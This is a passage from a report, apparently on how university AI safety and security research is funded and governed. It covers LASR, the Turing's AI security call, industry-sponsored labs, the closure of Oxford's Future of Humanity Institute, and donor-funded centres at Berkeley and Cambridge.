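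Newcastle gave a minimum figure for Lenovo's laboratory. Imperial gave none, but its doctoral places allow a rough estimate of part of the cost. UKRI pays its new AI labs about £190,000 for a four-year studentship. At that rate, twelve students with 42 months of funding each would cost about £2 million, before any overseas fees. This would be a small fraction of what the company spent on Thomson.

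Mary Ryan, Imperial's vice-provost for research, said at the launch that the lab combined the university's "academic excellence and independence" with the company's expertise. Outsiders cannot check whether the contract protects that independence, though it may well do so.

### A government laboratory in several places

The government launched LASR at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* puts its initial funding at £8.22 million. The money came from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across government departments (LASR, 2024).

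The laboratory's location is slightly unclear. Plexal quotes the minister as announcing a new laboratory "at the University of Oxford", but LASR's version of the quotation omits those words. The omission makes sense because LASR is a network of existing groups.

| Partner | Main part in LASR |
|---|---|
| Oxford | Ten doctoral students across five departments, and research on AI supply chains and national preparedness |
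| Alan Turing Institute | Research on weaknesses in AI models, done partly with other universities |
| Queen's University Belfast | A place for companies and academics to develop and demonstrate secure AI |
| Plexal | Work with companies and investors, including a space in London |

The partners do not appear to have published how they divide the money. At UKRI's figure of £190,000 per student, Oxford's ten students would cost £1.9 million, a little under a quarter of the original sum. Belfast's part builds on its Cyber-AI Hub, a separate government programme that runs from 2023 to 2027, according to DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026). LASR could therefore continue after one of the facilities it relies on loses its main grant.

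By May 2025, LASR was funding the ten doctorates, nine researchers at the Turing and work at eight universities.

### Who sets LASR's questions

The government sets the general direction. Its foreign and science departments, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre are partners. The first aim in LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* is to strengthen national security and defence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists "strategic alignment with national objectives" among its concerns, and Plexal's *LASR work commences* adds a commitment to commercialise results where appropriate. No public document seems to explain who has the final say over an individual project.

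The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for proposals that closed in September 2024, is the best guide to how the government buys this kind of research. It invited universities to join a multi-year AI security programme run closely with government agencies. The call doesn't mention LASR, which was launched twelve weeks later. The two are probably connected, because the same part of the Turing does the institute's LASR work and both cover how to detect interference with a model and how to build safeguards against misuse.

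Applicants had to fit their projects to a long list of questions. Many of these questions were fairly academic, such as whether compressing a model makes it easier to attack, or whether its mathematical structure can reveal tampering. The Turing preferred theory to experiments and asked researchers to report approaches that failed, which journals seldom publish. It postponed technical work on AI as a cyber weapon until after the first year, partly because the results could be sensitive.

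The Turing paid £50,000 to £200,000 per project and, unlike UKRI, covered the full economic cost. But projects lasted only three to six months and had to finish by 31 March 2025. Universities could not recruit anyone for them, and the largest award would pay for about four existing postdoctoral researchers for six months. Applicants could propose another year's work, with no guarantee of funding.

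Researchers had to attend monthly meetings, some with a technical partner from the programme. The work was not classified, but they might need basic security screening. They also needed the programme's approval to publish. The Turing promised that approval would "not be unreasonably withheld", but the call set no deadline for a decision.

Oxford's doctoral students probably have more freedom, because a doctorate has to make an original contribution and takes years. The university describes their research as both fundamental and applied.

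### Whether the government has renewed LASR

The government has given LASR more money but does not appear to have announced a formal renewal or an end date. In May 2025, it announced another £7 million in *Cyber sector is target for growth as Government supports businesses*, bringing the known total to about £15.2 million. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, joined at the same time to run challenges and build a demonstrator in north-west England. Oxford had expected the first government money to attract substantial investment from industry, but the announcement does not include a sum from Cisco.

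The laboratory was still active in 2026. Plexal and Cisco invited small companies to apply by 5 January for a programme on AI supply chain security, and Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names three that joined it. This is evidence that the industry programme continued, but it provides little information about the university research.

In February 2026 the security minister, Jarvis (2026), told Parliament the Integrated Security Fund's spending plans for the next three years. The fund's cyber and technology budget falls from £118.5 million in 2026-27 to £100.5 million in 2028-29, and ministers can redirect 20 per cent of the fund's allocations in each of the last two years. The budget is large enough to continue LASR at its present size, but Jarvis did not mention the laboratory in that statement or in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), which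 announced £90 million for cyber resilience that April.

The published allocations end in March 2029, six months before a student who began a four-year doctorate in October 2025 would finish. Oxford may already have set aside the money for its ten students, but a second group would depend on decisions the government has not made public.

### An insurer and a research council

Edinburgh's partnership with the insurer AXA combines company and public money. The University of Edinburgh's *New partnership aims to develop insurance for AI risks* describes a £2 million project with Warwick and Oxford, partly funded by EPSRC, on how to measure the risks of AI well enough to insure them. An insurer could then price the risk that a driverless car or medical device fails.

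AXA's interests differ from those of a company that sells AI. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates how often a system fails, so it has good reason to want accurate findings, even when they are unfavourable. It may be less keen to publish a method that helps its competitors set their prices. EPSRC's involvement should help, because a research council expects results to be public. However, Edinburgh has not published the project's length or how much each funder pays.

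### Evidence on sponsors' influence

Studies have found that industry money is widespread in AI research, but they show less clearly what it changes. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the public CVs of 135 academics who worked on AI at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Toronto. They could establish the funding history of 83, and 48 of these (58 per cent) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies. The count covers whole careers, so it includes small fellowships from long ago, and academics who received funding are not necessarily biased.

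*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used the text of papers in a large online archive to identify their subjects. Research involving companies was less varied than purely academic work. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less on other methods, on health and on the social and ethical effects of AI. This supports the worry that sponsors shape what gets studied. But the study compares people who work with companies to people who don't, and companies may choose academics who already share their interests.

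Better evidence on cause and effect comes from a study of university research in general. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina and colleagues, 2023) followed researchers at 22 American universities after large, temporary cuts in federal funding for their narrow fields. The researchers had not chosen the cuts, so interests they shared with sponsors are less likely to explain the results. Private money replaced some of the lost funding. The researchers published less, especially basic research, and produced more patents, a larger share of which belonged to companies. Some of that change may come from having less money overall rather than from the private sponsors.

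Sponsors can also affect results. In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Industry-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a treatment worked. There does not seem to be a comparable review of AI safety research, and one would be harder to do because researchers rarely test the same system in the same way. The medical finding is a reason to check sponsored evaluations of AI models carefully, but the 27 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how inaccurate they are.

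A government sponsor can narrow the research even though it has no product to defend. LASR favours research on attacks and national defence over, for instance, research on unfair decisions by public bodies. A security agency may also have legitimate reasons to delay a paper that describes a working attack, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish these from a wish to avoid embarrassment.

### What companies can offer

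Supporters of sponsored laboratories reply that universities cannot study the most capable systems without help. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Even Thomson, which started from an existing model, cost about as much as EPSRC pays for three of its large AI hubs.

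This argument is stronger for data than for computing. A government can buy computers and share them, as Britain does with its Isambard-AI supercomputer, and Imperial has its own cluster. But a government cannot easily recreate a company's decades of legal material or its knowledge of how lawyers use AI at work. LASR's researchers can also learn from agencies that see real attacks. Without such access, independent academics might miss the most important failures, even if they can choose their questions freely.

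### Terms that would protect independence

A university can accept the data and still limit the sponsor's control. The most important term is a fixed deadline for the sponsor's review, which could be the usual three months or so, after which the researchers can publish whether or not the sponsor has replied. The contract should also state that the sponsor cannot ask for changes to findings, including those about its own products. The Turing's promise not to withhold approval unreasonably is weaker, because a researcher who disagrees has to show that the refusal is unreasonable while the work gets older.

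To give academics more say over what is studied, a sponsored laboratory could give them a majority on the steering committee and a share of the budget to spend without the sponsor's agreement. At Imperial, this money might pay for a study of whether legal AI helps people who cannot afford a lawyer, even if the findings were bad for Thomson Reuters' sales.

Ownership matters most for evaluation methods. If a company owned a tool like CapTrack outright, it could stop the university from using the tool to test the company's own models or a competitor's. Giving the university a permanent right to use the lab's methods in research and teaching would prevent this, and the company could still sell its own products. If a result depends on private data, the contract could let an independent researcher check it under a confidentiality agreement.

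Students need separate protection. The sponsor could commit each student's full stipend at the start, as UKRI does at its new AI labs, so that a dispute or change of strategy does not end a doctorate halfway. Students who also work for the sponsor should have a supervisor who does not, and should disclose both roles in their papers.

A director who wants another five years of funding may quietly avoid subjects the sponsor dislikes, and no contract can prevent this. A second funder reduces the temptation only if it provides enough money to keep the researchers employed after the sponsor leaves.

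## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford: a donor-funded institute closed by its host

The Future of Humanity Institute studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction, and took up AI safety years before most universities did. It closed in April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent, whereas sponsored laboratories usually close when the sponsor stops paying. Its host, the University of Oxford, had stopped it from raising money and hiring, and then declined to renew its staff's contracts.

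### From three years to nineteen

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article by Ough based on interviews with former staff, describes the funding as a small part of a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across disciplines. But the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments and accounts.

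At first Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. One of them was Anders Sandberg, who stayed until the end. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, recalls that the team sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He gives these figures for its main funders:

| Funder | Amount | Dates | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
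| James Martin, through the Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006 to 2012 | Starting and running the institute |
| Martin School's technology programme | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor | 2012 to 2014 | Effects of future technology |
| Amlin, a company that insures other insurers | £0.9 million | 2013 to 2016 | Errors that insurers' risk models share |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Not specified |
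| Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit | $1.8 million | 2015 | AI safety |
| European Research Council | €2 million | After 2014 | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 | General support |

*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, also mentions £1 million from Elon Musk in 2015. This is probably the same money as the Future of Life Institute's, because Musk funded most of that organisation's first grants.

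Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave the institute two grants totalling £14.9 million, about three and a half times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the previous eleven years. With this money the institute grew, and just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff as well as interns and visitors. A new programme let young researchers spend two years there, and scholarships supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

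By then most of the researchers were not philosophers, as Bostrom pointed out in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, but the Faculty of Philosophy still had to approve and administer their jobs. Sandberg writes that the institute found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Ough adds that the institute had become larger than the faculty, though he doesn't give the faculty's size.

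The 2018 grant was the largest donation the faculty had ever received, and the faculty was poorly equipped to spend it. Sandberg attributes the unspent money partly to the faculty's "limited" capacity to handle recruitment and partly to the later hiring freeze. Many foundation grants pay little towards overheads. If this one did too, the faculty took on much extra administration without the money to pay for it.

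### What it takes to accept a gift or fill a post

Legally, anyone who gave the institute money was giving it to Oxford. At a British university, a large gift normally needs several approvals before a researcher can spend any of it:

1. The fundraising office checks who the donor is and where the money came from.
2. A committee considers gifts that might harm the university's reputation or limit academic freedom.
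3. The department that will manage the money agrees to the donor's conditions and to any costs the gift does not cover.
4. An authorised officer accepts the gift, and the finance office sets up an account for it.

A research grant goes through the research office instead, which checks the budget and signs the agreement.

Even with the money, a director cannot hire until the department agrees that it needs the post and can manage it, and the personnel office places the job on the university's pay scale. A panel then chooses the candidate. The institute's panels included faculty members from outside the institute, which Sandberg says pushed the early appointments towards people with conventional academic records. The university may also have to sponsor a visa for someone from abroad.

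The university has good reasons for these checks, since it is liable if a donor turns out to be a criminal or a manager treats an employee unlawfully. But the checks also let a host block a centre's work without judging its research. A department can say that it has no one to manage another grant, and the donor cannot avoid this by paying the centre directly.

Even an approved grant could be hard to use. By one institute administrator's count, it took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's faculty account after both the funder and the university had agreed to it. Staff jokingly adopted "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, as a unit of work.

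Some of the money offered to the institute never reached it. Ough's 2025 book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, which has a chapter on the institute, describes a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 in the first wave. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic funding. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion did not happen.

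### From the freeze to the closure

In 2019 the institute's staff listed things that might destroy it. Many suggested trouble with the university's administration, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

The freeze began in 2020 and covered fundraising as well as hiring. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it, while Ough attributes it to the university and dates it to late that year. The institute negotiated occasional exceptions, but it could no longer replace people as they left.

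That was especially damaging because the institute gave new staff contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends the practice as a way to take chances on unusual candidates, since dismissing permanent staff at Oxford is very hard. But it depended on continued hiring. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts of three years and the usual proportion had stayed, a complete freeze would have left 12 after three years. Sandberg concedes in a blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

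The largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned that August. The institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size by the time Tanya Singh, the senior administrator, left in June 2022. She had sometimes worked 22-hour days, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. The institute also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

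Staff discussed hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also talked to the physics department about a transfer. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging that plan, but Ough cites no evidence for this. At one point the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which staff say was badly received. By contrast, one American university reopened a closed engineering centre because its industrial advisers asked for it, so a donor's support evidently helps only if the host is willing to listen.

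In January 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute until August. During that time, the university told staff who asked about their future that this was a matter for Bostrom, their director.

The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a member of the university's IT staff who had come for his computer. The institute formally closed on 16 April.

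None of this required a donor to withdraw. The freeze reduced the staff, so the university had fewer people to deal with when it closed the institute.

### Who blames whom

Sandberg describes the institute's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". As an employee from 2006, he saw how long each request took and who left, but he was not present when the faculty made its decisions. He was also losing his job. Oxford's archive entry for the final report (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) shows that he deposited the report four days before the institute closed.

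His account is more credible because he also criticises the institute. He admits that it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take what it told them. In his blog post, he compares Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that "grew too big for its hole", and he accepts that it kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

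Bostrom blames "a pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy". The only specific reason anyone has reported comes from him, and as director he dealt with the university himself. He says Oxford told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He also says he asked whether the 1996 email had played any part and that the university said it had not. Ough reports that Oxford has not contradicted this.

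Oxford has said little about its decision to close the institute. It told Cherwell that the closure had been "difficult" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. It may have had to keep some personnel matters confidential, but it could have explained the freeze without discussing any individual.

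Ough's account is the fullest and includes criticism of both sides. But most of his named sources worked at the institute, and the chair of the faculty declined to comment. Bostrom also hosts the book chapter on his own website. Even so, Ough presents evidence that the institute was difficult to host. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

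In his resignation letter, which Ough has read, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's ideas but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that this "set us back administratively by about a year".

Other writers emphasise the controversies around the institute. Cherwell's article recounts the 1996 email and quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who called the institute's work "eugenics on steroids". It also mentions the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who donated to effective altruism. This movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, had close ties to the institute. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* calls effective altruism and several of the institute's other interests "pernicious ideologies". These articles show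 that the institute had come to embarrass some people, but neither offers evidence that this led to its closure.

The scandals also came too late to have started the freeze, which began at least two years before Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in autumn 2022 and the email became public in January 2023. Either scandal could have affected the decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts, but the university had told Bostrom that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

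The faculty's limited capacity is the only explanation for the closure that both sides support. Sandberg says the faculty could not recruit people fast enough to spend the 2018 grant, and Oxford reportedly gave much the same reason. The two sides disagree about who was to blame, and probably both were. The institute's staff thought the faculty had created the administrative work with needless rules, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism suggests that the institute created some of it by not following the rules.

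### What remains unexplained

Nobody has published the reasons for the freeze. Many British universities restricted hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the freeze may have begun as part of a wider measure. That would not explain why it also covered fundraising or why it lasted so long. It is also unclear whether the faculty could have ended it alone or needed the university's agreement.

Lack of capacity also doesn't fully explain the closure. Within four months, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which would also study big questions about AI and human flourishing, though it may have been smaller or had its own administrators. The Global Priorities Institute, another centre in the faculty with links to effective altruism, was still open when Ough published his article in November 2024. Ough considers it more conventional, which may have made it easier to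 manage. The faculty could evidently support research of this general kind, so the problem seems to have been with this particular institute.

Two questions matter to any centre in a similar position: what happened to the unspent part of the £13.3 million, and how the staff's employment ended. A university normally has to return unspent money or agree a new use with the donor, and neither Oxford nor Sandberg says which it did. Future of Humanity Institute, the closure statement on the institute's website, mentions only contracts that the faculty would not renew. But Sandberg had worked there for 18 years, and fixed-term staff usually become permanent after four. Oxford may have had to make the institute's longest-serving staff redundant or show why they were still on temporary contracts.

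### Where the people and the research went

Some of the institute's work had already moved elsewhere in Oxford. A programme on technology and employment continued at the Martin School, and the research on insurers' models passed to the university's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Sandberg says the institute intended to start work on neglected subjects and hand it over once others took them seriously.

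Most of the people and groups whom Ough and Sandberg trace have since left universities.

| Person or group | Where they went | Part of a university? |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance team | Centre for the Governance of AI, from 2021 | No |
| Nick Bostrom | Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded | No |
| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Centre at the Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm | No |
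| Toby Ord, author of a book on existential risk | Oxford Martin School; by 2025 Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford | At first |
| Fin Moorhouse, who worked with Ord | Forethought | No |
| Stuart Armstrong, AI safety researcher | A start-up he co-founded | No |

Bostrom's current post comes from his own *Media resources and contact information*. He told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia".

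The list is biased towards well-known people. Ough says dozens of others went to AI companies, think tanks and government, but nobody seems to have published a full count, so it is unclear how many of the 40 or so staff at the institute's peak still do research on AI safety. Jan Leike, who left long before the closure, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

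### What leaving a university gains and costs

The Centre for the Governance of AI is the clearest case for judging whether leaving the institute helped a team, because it was the institute's largest team and left while the institute was still open. Allan Dafoe had started it there as a programme in 2017. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has had "great success" since.

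Independence gave the team the powers that the institute had lost. An independent organisation can accept donations and hire people without asking a philosophy faculty. It can set its own salaries, whereas the institute had to pay its administrators on Oxford's scale. An independent organisation could also have hired the software engineers for Kulveit's COVID project, perhaps within weeks.

An independent centre has to arrange the trustees, accountants, insurance, offices and employment law advice that a host university would otherwise provide, and its donors have to pay for them. It has no teaching income to support it between grants. It cannot award degrees, so its researchers can supervise doctoral students only in partnership with a university. If one foundation provides most of its money, that foundation can close it almost as easily as Oxford closed the institute.

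A team that leaves also cannot assume it will keep its grants, because the university normally has to agree to transfer them. A university that wants a centre to leave may be more willing to agree than one that wants to keep it.

The university's name is harder to value. A poem Bostrom wrote in 2018 suggests that he wanted to be at Oxford because an eccentric institute would attract less ridicule in a place full of academic gowns. The name probably helped more in 2005, when few academics took the risks of AI seriously, than it would now, when governments and companies employ people to study them. In the institute's last years, staff still valued the name enough to be reluctant to leave.

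The governance team's success does not show that any group would do better outside a university, because the team was already large and its subject was becoming popular with funders. A smaller group without a reliable donor might have closed within a year or two. The comparison does suggest that timing matters. The team left within about a year of the freeze, before the institute had lost many staff. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on the institute in 2019 or 2020, when it was near its peak. By the time the faculty decided not to renew the last contracts, the institute had a much smaller team left to move.

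## Berkeley and Cambridge: donor-funded centres after their first grants

Three other university centres that began with private money were still open in 2026, two years after Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has depended mainly on one foundation. At Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) started with a ten-year grant from a research charity, while the older Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has relied on a series of smaller gifts and grants.

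### Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, founded CHAI in 2016. He argues that giving a machine a fixed goal is dangerous because its designers will leave out something people care about. CHAI studies machines that try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions, and to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something wrong. Much of the research is mathematics and machine learning, which computer science departments already value.

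Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended the centre's main grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded them. Open Philanthropy describes the launch grant, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* record the later grants to the university. Some money went instead to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity outside the university that helps academic research groups.

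| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launching the centre |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 | 2 years | Research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers |
| After January 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | 2 years | Machine-learning researchers and other help for CHAI |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Renewal and expansion |
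| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 | 2 years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

These grants total about $18.9 million, excluding payments to BERI in 2017 and January 2019. The renewal raised the foundation's average funding for the university from $1.1 million to $2.4 million a year. It came about seven months before the launch grant was due to end, so the centre could plan its next appointments without a gap.

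Open Philanthropy made the first grant mainly to help establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for researchers to enter. That argument is weaker now that many universities, companies and governments work on the subject, so a centre may need a new case for its next grant even if it achieved what its first donor wanted.

### Who pays whom at CHAI

Berkeley pays its professors' normal salaries because they teach and do research in its departments. Grants can add summer pay, which many American academic contracts do not cover, but professors keep their permanent jobs when a grant ends. CHAI's original group also included academics employed by Cornell and Michigan, so Berkeley could add expertise without creating more permanent posts.

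The donors' money can therefore go mainly to students, postdoctoral researchers, administrators and computing. If research funding runs out, a doctoral student can often earn a stipend by teaching undergraduates, or win a fellowship. CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) describes a student with support from an outside programme. Postdoctoral researchers and administrators seldom have these alternatives, so they are at greater risk.

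BERI, a charity, offers another way to employ people. One Good Ventures grant included a year's support for machine-learning researchers whom BERI hired to work with CHAI, and an Open Philanthropy grant paid for interns through BERI. A separate employer can appoint an engineer without asking the university to create a post, which might have solved some of the Oxford institute's problems. But the university still has to cooperate, because an outside employee may want a desk, a computer account or access to university data.

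### CHAI after its second grant

The second grant would have run until January 2026 if its five years began in January 2021, or until about August 2026 if they began when the first grant finished. Either way, it should now be over unless the foundation extended it. Good Ventures updated the amount in April 2024 but does not explain the change or give a new end date.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced a third large grant. CHAI was still asking for donations on its website in 2026, and the latest annual report listed there covers the period to May 2023. The centre may have unspent money, private gifts or project grants that it has not publicised, and the professors can continue much of the research through their departments, so this is not evidence that it is about to close. But outsiders cannot tell how many researchers CHAI can now afford, or for how long.

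### Ten years from the Leverhulme Trust

The Leverhulme Trust, set up under the will of the soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme, funds research in almost every field except medicine. CFI won its £10 million in an open competition and was one of four new centres the Trust chose, according to Trinity College, Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, explains that the proposal came from CSER, where he was executive director. The new centre was to cover topics beyond catastrophic risk, such as autonomous weapons and the social effects of AI.

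The philosopher Huw Price, who already held a Cambridge professorship, led CFI at first. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten projects, on subjects from aligning AI with human values to AI's effects on democracy. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. A project could end or lose its leader without closing the centre.

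A Leverhulme centre also costs its host a good deal. University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for academics preparing bids for the next round, assumes the Trust will keep its previous rules. Under those rules, the grant can pay to replace up to a third of a leader's working time for three years, while the centre lasts up to ten. It does not pay to replace the time of other academics on the project. Glasgow also suggests that a host offer about one doctoral studentship for every £1 million of grant. For a £10 million centre, ten studentships would add £1.9 million to the cost, at the £190,000 that UKRI pays per student at its new AI labs.

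Cambridge does not seem to have published what it contributed to CFI. If it offered a similar package, it had much more invested in the centre than a university that only administers a donor's grant. Managers who have lent staff to a centre for a decade may also be more open to keeping some of them there afterwards, though nothing obliges them to.

### When the Leverhulme money ends, and what replaces it

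CFI launched in October 2016, so a ten-year grant counted from then ended in October 2026. Neither Cambridge nor the Trust appears to have published the exact end date. The Trust may have counted from a different date, since the centre expected most research posts to begin only in April 2017.

CFI's first grant gave it ten years, far longer than the UKRI hubs have, but its founders knew from the start that they would need further funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that they would try to build "longer-lasting funding on top of this". There is no sign of a single new grant of the same size. Instead, CFI has added projects with their own funders. The Cambridge Faculty of English reports a major grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for research on how different cultures imagine AI. Village, a commercial database of organisations and their funding, lists $2.2 million from the German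 foundation Stiftung Mercator in March 2022.

Those grants keep research going but may not pay for the staff who run the centre. In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge asks donors and companies to help provide the resources the centre needs.

A second Leverhulme award would be difficult to get. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice to Cambridge researchers about an earlier round, states that new centres should not duplicate existing ones of comparable size. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024) announces three new centres chosen in 2025, including one on how human life and AI interact. The Trust was thus still willing to start another centre in the field, much as the US National Science Foundation preferred new engineering centres to second awards for old ones.

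### The branches outside Cambridge

The original grant also supported branches, which CFI called "spokes", at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Russell. This gave CFI access to senior researchers whom Cambridge did not have to employ, and linked CHAI to a second source of money.

Oxford's branch was part of the Future of Humanity Institute and its parent organisation, according to Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). CFI's description of itself on Village mentions only Imperial and Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute's closure probably ended the Oxford branch, if it had not already stopped.

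Imperial's branch was active in late 2023, when Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, worked there two days a week. She helped engineers design technology around people's wellbeing and autonomy. There is less public evidence of joint work with Berkeley, and none that either branch has its own funding after the Leverhulme grant. Both could continue at little cost as collaborations between academics with jobs elsewhere, but probably with less joint research.

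### CSER's path from seed money to an endowed chair

CSER is older than CFI and never had a ten-year core grant. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, founded it with Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn in 2012. It studies several threats besides AI, including pandemics, nuclear war and very large volcanic eruptions. CSER says that two other donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, added to Tallinn's first gift.

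Later funders gave money for more specific purposes. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a three-year project under Rees that ended in November 2022. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists a $1 million grant and says the institute's support had let CSER offer its next director a five-year post. According to the grant summary, CSER could not have recruited a director without the money. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023.

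CSER thus needed a donor to pay its director's salary, whereas Berkeley already paid Russell's. Connelly left the post before the five years of funding ended, and the political scientist S. M. Amadae has replaced him.

The software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg later made a more durable gift, a multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship of global risk within CSER, as described in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. Rees called it "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". At the usual 4 per cent a year, an illustrative $5 million would produce $200,000, enough for a professor and perhaps some travel but not a research team. The professor could, however, apply for grants every year without first having to raise their own salary. If future directors hold the chair, CSER also will not have to find a new donor each time the post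 becomes vacant.

### One institute for three centres

Cambridge launched its Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023, nearly three years before CFI's Leverhulme grant was due to end. It contains CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI and robotics as well as studying them. The institute calls itself an "umbrella structure" in which the three centres continue their own work.

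They share a building and belong to the School of Arts and Humanities, a division of the university that contains several faculties. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* presents the institute as a way to bring engineers together with philosophers, historians and social scientists. It does not mention the end of the Leverhulme money as a motive. The timing would have suited CFI anyway, because the centre could settle into the new structure while it still had its core grant.

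The institute spends about £6 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from June. CFI's Leverhulme grant averaged £1 million a year, and some of it went to the other universities, so losing the grant removes at most about a sixth of the shared institute's spending. It could be a much larger share of CFI's own budget, which Cambridge does not publish separately.

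The manager's post is permanent and covers finance, recruitment, buildings and grant applications for the whole institute. The permanence is valuable because a centre with only a few researchers may struggle to keep a good administrator between grants. The manager reports to a senior official of the School, which also has its own personnel team. At Oxford, by contrast, a single faculty had to handle an institute that had grown larger than the faculty.

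A shared structure also carries risks, because the School can now decide the future of three centres at once. A manager looking for savings may ask why the university needs all three when, for example, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI both work on responsible AI. A merger could eliminate one of the centres even if researchers kept their jobs. There was no sign of this in summer 2026, when the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed all three and was announcing new projects.

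### What master's courses add

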